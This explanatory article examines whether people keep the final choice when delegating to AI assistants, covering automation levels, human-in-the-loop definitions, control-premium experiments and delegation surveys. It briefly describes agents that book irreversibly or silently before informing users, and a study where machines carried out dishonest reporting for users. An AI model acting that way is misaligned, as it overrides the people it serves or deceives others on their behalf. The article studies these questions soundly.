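# Do people keep the final choice when they delegate to fluent AI assistants?

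## What it means to keep the final choice

Delegating to an AI assistant means letting software make or carry out a decision that would otherwise be one's own. The software usually contains a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from an enormous body of it. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment form, and an assistant that can act through such tools is called an AI agent. People use agents to answer mail, write and run code, compare insurance policies and buy things. In each of these tasks, a decision takes effect at a particular moment, such as when the message is sent or the money leaves the account. The final choice is the last decision before that moment, and it includes the right to refuse or change the action. Someone who delegates can keep the final choice, share it with the assistant or give it up.

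Engineers began to study this division of labour decades before language models existed, and economists studied a similar one between superiors and subordinates. With AI assistants, the customer is now also the supervisor. Companies that sell chat assistants warn that their systems make mistakes and advise users to check anything important, and agents ask their users for approval as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) examines this double role.

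Suppose a traveller has to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday and asks an assistant to arrange the flight. The assistant might only list suitable flights, recommend one, pick one and ask for approval before paying, book one immediately and give the traveller a few hours to cancel, or book one without telling the traveller. All five approaches can lead to the same booking, but the traveller's part in the decision differs.

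### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the flight, gathering information means searching airlines and fares, and analysing it means comparing connections, journey times and the total price with a bag. Choosing an action means picking a flight, and carrying it out means paying for that flight.

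A machine can take over each stage to a different degree, so there is often no single answer to whether the assistant or the traveller "did it". A traveller who insists on pressing the payment button has kept the last stage. But if the assistant ran the search and could not read the site of the airline with the best flight, the traveller never had the chance to choose that flight. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Someone who used to read timetables now reads a summary and has to catch mistakes in it, which is a different task.

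For the stages of choosing and acting there is an older and finer scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with vehicles that an operator controls from a distance, and they described ten levels of automation. In the wording that Parasuraman and colleagues later gave them, the levels come to this:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
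2. It offers the full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its own program so determines.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

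The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the final choice because it reverses the effect of silence. A traveller who never answers gets no ticket at level 5 but gets one at level 6.

A single automation level can't fully describe an assistant that automates some stages of a decision more than others. An assistant that shows three flights and waits is at level 3 for the choice, but it may have run the search at something like level 10, dropping dozens of flights by a rule the traveller never saw.

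Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, adapted the idea to current software and named five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle or needs a sign-off. An observer can watch the log and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the history from the undersea scale to the present and adopts these five roles.

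A traveller has more influence over a booking as a consultant than as an approver. An agent that consults the traveller asks whether a stopover would be acceptable, then searches. An agent that seeks approval selects the 07:15 first, then asks for confirmation. The traveller can say no in both cases, but only consultation lets them state their preferences before the agent narrows the options to one.

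Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent stop and ask before every step, or let a less capable one work alone on a simple task. Practice seems to support this view. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build the software around the model, operators can adjust the level of autonomy for each task and tool. Whether the assistant asks before it pays therefore depends on how someone has configured it as well as on how good the model is.

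### Before, during or after

A coarser vocabulary sorts systems by when a person can act, and much of it comes from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that use force only on a human command (human-in-the-loop), robots that select and attack targets under an operator who can override them (human-on-the-loop), and robots that do so without any human input (human-out-of-the-loop). When these terms are applied to civilian software, a person in the loop acts before anything takes effect, while a person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop or correct it. If the system is fully autonomous, people learn what it did only afterwards, if at all.

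*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies Baum and Laux's taxonomy to a workplace system. Baum and Laux hold that being in the loop differs in kind from being on the loop. A person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which produces nothing without them. A person on the loop is outside a process that runs by default, but can prevent, modify or override its output. A practical test is whether the process would finish while the person is away. For example, if a flight stays unbooked while the traveller is at lunch, the traveller is in the loop.

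Writers define the labels differently. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose definitions appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*, described human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. Its definition of human-on-the-loop includes intervention while the system is still being designed, so an engineer who never hears of the Lisbon trip could qualify. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* defines human-in-the-loop broadly enough to include people who label data. A customer who reads the phrase on a product page therefore can't tell from it whether anyone can stop a particular action. For the final choice, the useful sense is the narrow one, in which nothing takes effect until a person approves it.

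Applied to the flight, the levels and the timing give the following answers.

| What the assistant does | Level | When the traveller can act | Who holds the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists options | 2 or 3 | Before booking | The traveller, among the flights shown |
| Recommends one | 4 | Before booking | The traveller |
| Asks for a yes | 5 | Before booking | The traveller, as a right to refuse |
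| Books, with a cancellation window | Between 6 and 7 | Until the window closes | Shared: the assistant's choice stands unless the traveller steps in |
| Books silently | 8 to 10 | Afterwards, if at all | The assistant |

If cancelling is free and easy, a booking does not really bind until the cancellation window closes, so the traveller keeps the final choice until then. A cancellation fee changes this because part of the action took effect at once. A window that opens and closes while the traveller is asleep also changes it. Human Rights Watch made the same point about weapons when it counted a system as fully autonomous if a human is on the loop but the supervision is too limited to matter.

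Reversibility therefore matters as much as timing. If an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as "notification rather than control". An agent that writes "I've booked the 07:15, is that all right?" seems to be operating at level 5, but if the ticket is non-refundable, it is operating at level 7.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that no person could approve every action of an agent that carries out long chains of them. It recommends instead fixed points of human decision that depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* finds three arrangements common in working systems: approval before each consequential action, review after the action but before the system commits to the result, and a halt when some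 signal of risk appears. A travel assistant of the last type might choose an aisle seat without asking but stop at a fare above a limit. This spares the traveller many questions, but the assistant must then decide which of its actions are important enough to mention. Feng and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, because an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential.

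### Holding the right and losing the decision

A person can have the right to decide without their judgement determining the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board but limited control of it, and executives may in turn dominate the board.

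Information drives the split. In their model a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate, here a human one) face several possible projects and do not know at first which are good. Each can spend effort on finding out. A principal who succeeds picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. A principal who fails does best to accept the proposal, since a project picked blindly might be far worse. When the principal has formal authority, her expected payoff is

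E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her best project, E the probability that she informs herself, e the probability that the agent is informed, α the share of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite project, and g(E) the cost of her own effort. The first term is the case in which she really decides. The second is the case in which she signs what she receives, and there real authority lies with the agent.

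By the formula, the most she could gain by informing herself, before counting the effort, is B × (1 − e × α). Suppose the traveller is in her position and the best flight is worth 100 euros. If the assistant finds the relevant facts nine times in ten and its favourite flight is worth on average nine-tenths of the best one, approving unread yields 81 euros and checking can add at most 19. If both figures are one half, approving unread yields 25 euros and checking can add up to 75. A traveller with the better assistant has good reason to check less, and so will lose real authority more often while keeping full formal authority.

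On this account, rubber-stamping can be sensible, but it becomes a problem when the person has no time to do anything else. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who oversees too many activities, loses effective control and approves many projects that are not the best for her. Urgency has a similar effect. Their model fits software imperfectly. An employee may favour a project because it is good for his career. An assistant has no career, but the company behind it may earn more from some bookings than from others. A larger difference is that the principal in the model knows how well informed the agent tends to be and how closely his interests tend to match hers, while the traveller has to guess.

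Work on AI oversight draws a similar distinction. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in language-model applications, contrasts ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Baum and Laux ask whether the overseer and the system each form a judgement independently, or whether the system's way of presenting the case has become part of the overseer's thinking. A traveller whose only information about Lisbon flights comes from the assistant is in the second position, and may think hard about the proposal but still have no other information to check it against.

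### Fluency and conversational manner

If the traveller has to guess how good the assistant is, its writing is the most visible evidence. Fluency is how well-formed, assured and easy to read or hear an assistant's output is, whether or not it is correct. Conversational manner is the set of social cues that make an assistant resemble a person, such as back-and-forth dialogue, warmth, a voice or a name. Either can occur without the other, since a clean table of fares is fluent but not conversational, and a chatty assistant can ramble.

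Neither fluent writing nor a warm, pleasant voice is evidence that an assistant is accurate. Evidence for a claim turns up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. A language model can write "The 07:15 is direct and includes a cabin bag" with the same grammar and assurance whether or not the fare includes a bag, and to the extent that it does, the polish of the sentence doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. A colleague who explains a fare rule clearly has probably read it, but a language model can produce a clear explanation without having read the rule. Warmth and a pleasant voice are design choices, which a company can make without improving the search for flights.

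In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, a traveller who takes good prose as a sign of good information overestimates e and so checks too little. *LAAF* reports repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. It also notes that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly used simulated conditions, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is still an open question. It says reviewers need evidence, citations, information about uncertainty and clear criteria. For the flight, that might be a link to the airline's baggage page, which helps if the traveller opens it.

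### What studies measure

Researchers who study the final choice measure three outcomes. The first is whether people say they want control, as when a survey asks travellers if they would want to approve a booking. The second is whether people keep the right to decide, which researchers can see in how they use a setting or a contract, for instance whether they leave "ask before paying" switched on. The third is whether people exercise judgement, meaning whether the booking would have been different if the traveller had thought differently. To observe this, researchers usually need cases in which the assistant is wrong, so they can see who catches the error. Acting on an assistant's output is called reliance, or overreliance when the output is wrong.

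People's stated wish for control, their settings and their actual influence over decisions can differ in any direction. One traveller may say in a survey that a human must choose the flight, keep the approval setting on, and then approve every proposal within two seconds. Another may say they do not care and let the assistant book by itself, but read each confirmation and cancel the bad bookings in time. The first traveller would rank higher on control in both the survey and a record of their settings, although only the second has changed any bookings.

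*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the EU AI Act as expecting overseers to be able to intervene, to reverse or disregard an output, and to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on the machine too much. A company can build a button for the first two, but it can't supply alertness as directly, and alertness tends to fade in people who watch a system that rarely fails. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says evaluators should therefore measure whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether they recover a good result, not just whether an approval control exists.

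Even the approval rate is ambiguous. A traveller who refuses one proposal in fifty may be inattentive, or may have an assistant that is right forty-nine times out of fifty. Researchers can't tell these cases apart unless they know which proposals were bad.

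## Why people hold on to a decision, and why they give it away

Economists measure how much people want to make a decision themselves by the expected earnings they give up to do so, called the control premium. Suppose a woman can win 10 dollars, with a 60% chance if she makes a decision herself and a 66% chance if an agent makes it for her. Her expected earnings are 6.00 dollars if she decides and 6.60 dollars if she delegates. If she knows both chances and decides anyway, her control premium is 0.60 dollars, or about 9% of what she could expect from delegating.

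One choice gives only a lower bound on how much someone values deciding. If the same woman keeps the decision when the agent's chance is 66% but hands it over at 70%, she values deciding at between $0.60 and $1.00. Experimenters therefore offer people many such choices at different prices.

The premium is what someone pays to make a decision themselves when doing so brings no practical advantage. It doesn't cover a traveller who books her own flight because she knows which airports she dislikes. She expects a better flight, and may not care about control at all.

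### Putting a price on control

The 9% in the example is what the woman knowingly pays for control only if she knows the odds. Suppose she believes that her own chance is 70% when it is really 60%. She then values deciding at 7.00 dollars and delegating at 6.60, so she expects to gain 40 cents by deciding. In fact she loses 60 cents on average compared with delegating, and an observer who knew only the true odds and her choice would record a premium of 9%. But she decides because she is overconfident, and seeing her track record might change her mind. It wouldn't change the mind of someone who simply likes to decide.

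Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, separated the two motives by first asking people about their beliefs. The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, were each going to take a quiz of ten logic questions, and each had an anonymous partner with a different quiz. They previewed each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds, long enough to judge its difficulty but usually too short to find the answer. After each preview, they estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would later answer the question correctly.

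They learned only then that in the next stage they would make ten choices between two bets. In each choice, one bet paid 20 dollars if the participant correctly answered a particular question of her own, and the other paid 20 dollars if her partner correctly answered one of his. The screen showed her estimates of the two chances but not the questions, so she could base her choice only on those estimates. Everyone took the quiz afterwards.

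The computer drew the questions at random, so betting on oneself was the better bet about half the time. People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 50% of the choices. The participants were overconfident, so their own estimates implied a rate of 56.3%, but they bet on themselves in 59.9% of the choices. Their beliefs therefore explain only about two-thirds of the excess over 50%. The gap is wider in the journal version (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), where the rate predicted from beliefs is 56.4% and the actual rate is 64.9%.

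Participants accepted worse odds to keep control mostly when the difference was small. When their two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves in 65.8% of the choices, compared with a predicted 53.8%. When the estimates were more than twenty points apart, they nearly always chose the bet they thought more likely to win.

Owens and colleagues measured the premium by finding the point at which each person switched from one bet to the other. They found a consistent switching point for 69 of 84 participants. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on where they placed the switching point when the data allowed several. That is 8% to 15% of what the chosen bets earned on average.

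People varied widely around this average, however. On the stricter of the two calculations, 45 of the 69 had a premium of zero. Another 18 gave up money to rely on themselves, about 3 dollars each on average, and six gave up money to avoid relying on themselves. The typical person therefore did not pay a tenth of her earnings for control. Still, people with a zero premium tended to rely on themselves when it was free. Of the 26 who faced a tie between the two bets, 19 bet on themselves every time.

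In the 2012 experiment, a separate group of 22 of the 108 participants saw the questions and chose between the bets without estimating any chances. They bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices. The difference from the other groups is only weak statistical evidence, but it fits the suspicion that people hold back from an obviously worse bet when they can see the numbers. Outside a laboratory, people deciding whether to delegate rarely see the two chances side by side.

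People also know less about a partner than about themselves, and many dislike bets with unknown odds. To test whether this explained the premium, Owens and colleagues told some participants how confident the partner was, and told others this along with his score on an earlier quiz and the difficulty of the question. The average individual premium didn't fall with more information. But in the pooled choices of the best-informed group, the gap between the actual and predicted rates shrank to 0.4 percentage points. They attributed this to a few participants who often bet against themselves. That group had only 26 people, so a larger experiment might settle the question.

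The stated beliefs are also an unreliable benchmark. A common way to reward honest estimates is to have a computer draw a chance of winning at random. If the participant's estimate of her own chance is higher than the drawn one, her pay depends on her own answer. If it is lower, she plays a lottery with the drawn chance. Someone who wants only money does best by telling the truth, but someone who would rather depend on herself than on a lottery has a reason to exaggerate. If she believes her chance is 60% but states 66%, she bets on herself even when the computer offers a 63% lottery.

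*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* estimates that when people are rewarded in this way for stating their chances, they state them 18% higher than they believe because they value control. By that figure, at least 68% of apparent overconfidence is deliberate overstatement. Another version of the paper puts the minimum at 27%, so the size of the effect is unsettled. Owens and colleagues used this reward method and anticipated the bias. Some of what they count as overconfidence may be a desire for control, in which case their estimate of the control premium is too low.

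Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, avoided this problem with a three-step design that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own ability.

1. A participant plays a superior who can choose a project herself or leave the choice to a subordinate. Whoever chooses also decides how much effort to put in, and more effort makes success likelier.
2. Before she knows what the subordinate will do, she states the lowest effort from him at which she would hand over the decision. At exactly that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive to her.
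3. Each of the two options amounts to a lottery with known chances and payoffs. The experimenters later present both to her as plain lotteries, with no superior or subordinate, and find out what sure sum she would accept in place of each.

If she cares only about money and risk, the two sums should be equal, since she was indifferent between the options. But if she values the lottery from keeping control at 100 points and the one from delegating at 115, she required 15 extra points to delegate, and those 15 points are the value she puts on the right to decide. Her attitude to risk can't explain the gap, because it affects both sums. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their participants valued the right for its own sake.

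The two experiments measure the value people place on slightly different things. The quiz participants chose whose performance would count, but neither they nor their partners made decisions for each other. That is closer to doing a job oneself than to approving someone else's proposal. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, superiors held a right to choose between courses of action, which is closer to the final choice. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want to be the author of what happens to them and dislike it when somebody else shapes the result. That motive would apply to both experiments.

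### Distrust of machines or love of control?

In these experiments, people either made the decision themselves or left it to another person. Someone who refuses to leave a decision to a machine may have the same wish to decide, or may not trust the machine.

Two well-known findings about reliance on algorithms seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoid a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than a person does. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, attribute part of the difference to whether people have seen the algorithm fail, since they favor its advice when they have not.

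The experiments also differ in who makes the final choice. Logg and colleagues mostly gave people advice they could use to revise their own estimates, so they kept the final choice. Dietvorst and colleagues had people give up that choice by committing in advance to either an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Logg and colleagues also found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to pick between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

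*Don't patronize me!* summarises a finding from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018): people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could influence the result slightly. If people had simply thought the forecasts were bad, being able to adjust them slightly should have done little to reassure them. The result therefore fits a wish for authorship better than distrust of the forecast as a whole, though the test is imperfect because a small correction can still remove a mistake that the user is sure about.

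It also shows how little control a designer has to give users to satisfy that wish, which matters for interfaces that let users edit a proposal. If an algorithm forecasts 70 and the user may change the number by up to 5, the result will be between 65 and 75 whatever she thinks. She can influence the result, but the algorithm still largely determines it.

Researchers can also tell the motives apart by comparing human and machine delegates. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) asked the same people how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. They ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one about hiring and one about forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both agents, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI agent than to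 the human one.

If distrust of machines were the main obstacle to delegation, participants should have preferred the human agent to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may be mostly a general preference for making one's own decisions, and that companies trying to build trust in AI may be working on the wrong problem. Overconfidence remains a rival explanation, because a participant can accept that the agent beats most people but believe that she is an exception, and so expect to lose nothing by refusing to delegate. Either explanation applies to human delegates as well as to AI.

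### What people trade for control

Schaap and colleagues studied how people weigh control against a better result. In each of three experiments, participants compared a human expert with an algorithm. Each of the two either gave advice and left the final decision to the user, or made the decision for her. The promised benefit of each was either high or low. Each participant saw one of the sixteen combinations and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

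In the first experiment, people imagined investing in the stock market, with a return of either 3% or 21%. The second repeated this with a real pound to invest. Participants who had chosen an adviser that left them the last word could press one button to buy or another to abort. In the third, people imagined a dating service that picked a partner for them with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers came from each factor. The first percentage is for what the algorithm offered and the second is for what the human expert did.

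| Experiment | Participants | Due to benefits | Due to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 211 | 25.5% and 20.1% | 1.4% and 2.0% |
| Investing, real money | 210 | 24.8% and 21.4% | 0.5% and under 0.1%, neither distinguishable from zero |
| Dating, imagined | 210 | 10.1% and 7.5% | 14.8% and 13.3% |

(The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but these samples add up to 631.)

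In the investment experiments, people favoured whichever option offered the higher return, and showed no significant overall preference for the algorithm or the human expert. For dating, control mattered more than accuracy. When only the algorithm left the choice of partner to the user, the average answer was 5.55, which clearly favoured the algorithm. When only the human expert did, the average fell to 2.22. When both gave the user equal control, people leaned slightly towards the human, at about 3.1.

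This is good evidence against a fixed dislike of algorithms, but weaker evidence about how much people value control in general. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, while 95% accuracy is only about a quarter better than 75%, so the benefit was harder to pass up in the investment experiments. The right to refuse may also have mattered less there, because few people have a view on where a share price will go in the next minute. Most people do know something about whom they would like to meet, so someone who insists on choosing her own date may expect to choose better than the service would. In that case, her insistence isn't a control premium.

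The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. A user may readily let an assistant pick an index fund but refuse to let it write to her sister. A general desire for control wouldn't predict this difference. Surveys show which tasks people say they would delegate.

### Reasons to hand a decision over

A theory of control does not easily explain why the six quiz participants paid to avoid relying on themselves. People have several ordinary reasons to give a decision away even when the delegate is no better at making it.

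One reason people delegate is to save effort. In the quiz experiment, everybody had to take the quiz anyway, so betting on themselves took no extra work. Outside the laboratory, though, deciding means work such as comparing fares or reading contracts. Suppose the woman with the 10-dollar prize values deciding at 80 cents. Deciding costs her only 60 cents in expected winnings, so she decides. But if she would also pay 50 cents to avoid thinking the matter through, deciding costs her 1.10 dollars in total, which is more than 80 cents, so she delegates. She likes control as much as before, but an observer who saw only her choice could easily conclude that she didn't care about it.

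People also delegate to avoid responsibility, and regret if things go badly. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, draw on earlier experiments in which people who had to choose for others delegated more often when both options were bad. They cared more about passing on the responsibility than about the delegate's expertise.

Hüholt and Szech tested whether an AI can serve this purpose in two experiments with more than 5,600 people. Participants had to choose between two real donations, either 5 dollars for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria or 7 dollars for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The mosquito net donation would go ahead unless the participant switched to the supplements. The experimenters paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate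 it to another participant they knew nothing about. Anyone who delegated would never learn which donation had been made.

In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person. Earlier research had mostly found that people object to machines making moral decisions. In much of that research, people judged hypothetical cases or commented as observers, whereas in these experiments they faced the decision themselves.

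Most people still kept the decision, whichever delegate was available. They preferred deciding for themselves to delegating, and preferred delegating to an AI over delegating to another person, as in the experiments of Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf.

In the second experiment, people were much more likely to delegate the decision if they found it difficult. Of those who found it very difficult, 41.0% delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. They may have wanted to save effort as much as to escape responsibility. People also rated the difficulty themselves, afterwards, so some may have called the decision difficult as an excuse for delegating it.

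To isolate the effect of responsibility, Hüholt and Szech told half the participants in the second experiment that the donation was hypothetical. Delegation to the AI was higher when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), while delegation to a person was lower when it was real (15.9% versus 20.7%). The researchers took the first result as a sign that people use an AI to shed responsibility when they bear some, but they hadn't expected the second result.

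The comparison is flawed because people who kept the decision had to choose between donations in the real version but not in the hypothetical one. Some of the rise in delegation to the AI may therefore come from people who wanted to avoid choosing, though this doesn't explain the fall in delegation to humans.

People also seemed to adjust their opinion of the AI to suit the situation. Participants rated how well an AI can make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to an AI gave an average rating of 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those whose delegate was a person rated AI at 2.47 on average in both cases. Whether a donation is real has no bearing on an AI's abilities, so Hüholt and Szech infer that people talked themselves into a better opinion of the AI because that made delegating easier to justify. The effect is small, and even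 the highest average is below the middle of the scale.

The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit this account, but they also fit a more innocent one. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. People may have used the AI as a respectable excuse to avoid responsibility, or they may have sincerely thought it would choose better than they would, which would be a practical reason to delegate. The figures for delegating to a person come from fewer than thirty people, too few to support a firm conclusion.

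Whether delegators escape blame is less clear. Hüholt and Szech cite one experiment in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if he had delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. In another, onlookers were less generous towards people who had delegated to a machine. A third found no clear difference in how responsible participants felt when they shared a decision with a computer rather than a human.

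Delegation can also make it easier for people to do things they would be ashamed to do directly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. They cheated more when a machine did the reporting for them, and most when they could give it a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, without spelling out a rule for lying. People routinely give goals this vague to assistants that take instructions in ordinary language.

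## Which decisions people say they want to keep

When researchers ask people about particular tasks, most answers fall between doing everything oneself and handing everything over. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, showed each participant one of 100 tasks and offered four arrangements: no AI, a person who leads with help from an AI, an AI that leads and checks with the person, and full automation. The most common choice was a person who leads with help, and no task had an average answer of full automation. Each task received only about ten answers, so the result for any single task means little. Participants also disagreed a good deal, and two of the most contentious tasks were cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner.

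In 2019, no assistant could do most of these tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, put a similar question to people who could already use AI agents. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults with some experience of AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine domains of life. Each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario from each domain, for a total of 2,601 judgements. They asked respondents to suppose that an AI could do the whole task and to say how much of it they would want the AI to do, from none (0) to the entire amount (4).

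| Domain | Two of the five scenarios | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels; chasing a lost bag | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | Practising a language; writing code | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes; adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions; budgeting | 2.07 |
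| Work | Preparing expense claims; reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Finding explanations for symptoms; tracking medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles; editing video | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

Overall, 15.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none". Eight of the nine averages are within half a point of each other. The average for mental health is well below the rest, and 31.8% of answers there were "none". The average for personal finance doesn't show how divided the answers were. There, 17.0% were "the entire amount" and 18.7% were "none", both higher than in the survey as a whole.

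People may give a task a low score because they value doing it themselves, not because they want to keep a decision. Someone who writes a journal to make sense of her week gains nothing if an AI writes it, even if she approves every entry. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted less of a task automated if they feared that automating it would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling.

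Trust had the strongest association with how much automation respondents wanted. They rated their trust in an AI agent to do the task from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation on the five-step scale, after adjustment for the domain, the respondent's background and other attitudes. People who had already used AI for the task also wanted 0.16 points more automation. Worry about privacy had no detectable association with the automation people wanted after adjustment for the other factors. But respondents rated their trust and their wish to delegate within minutes of each other, so a person who liked the idea of delegating a trip may have reported more trust for that reason.

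This can be true even if, as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude, people hold back from delegating mainly because they like to decide for themselves. Trust may explain why one person delegates more than another, or why the same person delegates travel decisions more readily than health decisions, while a general liking for control lowers everybody's answers. Comparing high answers with low ones would miss that liking because everybody shares it.

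### How many asked for the last word?

Wheeler and colleagues distinguish how much work an AI does from who has the authority to decide, but none of their rating questions covered authority. Their evidence on authority comes from an open-ended question about how the AI should perform the task, which they put to everyone who wanted at least a little automation.

The researchers conclude from the answers that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the task while a human keeps some involvement, oversight or final authority. One respondent wanted an AI to adjust health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

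Their own count shows that few answers were so explicit. One researcher sorted 2,156 usable answers, and an answer could fall into several categories. In 66.2% the respondent asked the AI to help, suggest or work alongside them, and in 48.0% to carry out the task or produce the result. Both requests appeared in 25.6%. Only 8.8%, or about 190 answers, explicitly kept review, approval, choice, override or the final decision for the human. (The total is itself slightly odd. About 2,185 judgements should have led to the open question, yet the paper counts 2,216 answers to it before the unusable ones drop out.)

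The case for bounded autonomy therefore rests largely on the answers that ask for help. A respondent who wrote "Help me check things and remind me" probably assumed that she would decide what to do next, but she didn't say so. Most answers support the claim that people want "involvement", but only about one in eleven supports the claim that they want final authority.

The true share of people who want to make the final decision is probably higher than 8.8%, because these respondents mentioned approval without being prompted. More would almost certainly have said they wanted it if asked directly. The open question also left out everyone who wanted no automation, and they would keep the decision along with the work. The 8.8% therefore measures how often approval comes to mind among people who are willing to delegate, and some of the other 91.2% may want it too.

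The respondents were also unusually keen on AI. Of the 289, 54% used a language model at least daily and 61.9% had a positive attitude to AI. By comparison, 24% of US adults used chatbots daily in February 2026 and about half did not use them at all (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

### Workers and the tasks in their own jobs

People might be expected to answer with more care about work they do every month. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks they knew from their own jobs, 844 tasks in all. To describe the part a person plays in each task, they devised a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

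- H1: the AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The workers rated each task between January and May 2025, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks based on what the technology could do at the time. Equal partnership (H3) was the level of human involvement workers chose most often in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. For the remaining tasks, about a quarter, the experts chose a higher level than the workers did.

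The experts judged that 16 occupations, including travel agents and computer programmers, consist mainly of H1 tasks. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. If experts rated current agents, they would probably move more tasks towards H1, which would widen the gap between experts and workers unless workers' preferences had also changed.

Shao and colleagues call the workers' ratings the "desired" level of human agency, but they asked how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker can believe that an AI needs constant supervision and wish that it didn't. Wheeler and colleagues asked almost the same question and, after adjustment, found no detectable link between the answers and how much of a task people wanted to automate. The gap between workers and experts may therefore be partly a disagreement about how good the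 software was, and either group could be wrong. Workers may not know what current systems can do, or may understate it because they fear for their jobs, while experts may not know what a job involves and agreed only moderately with one another.

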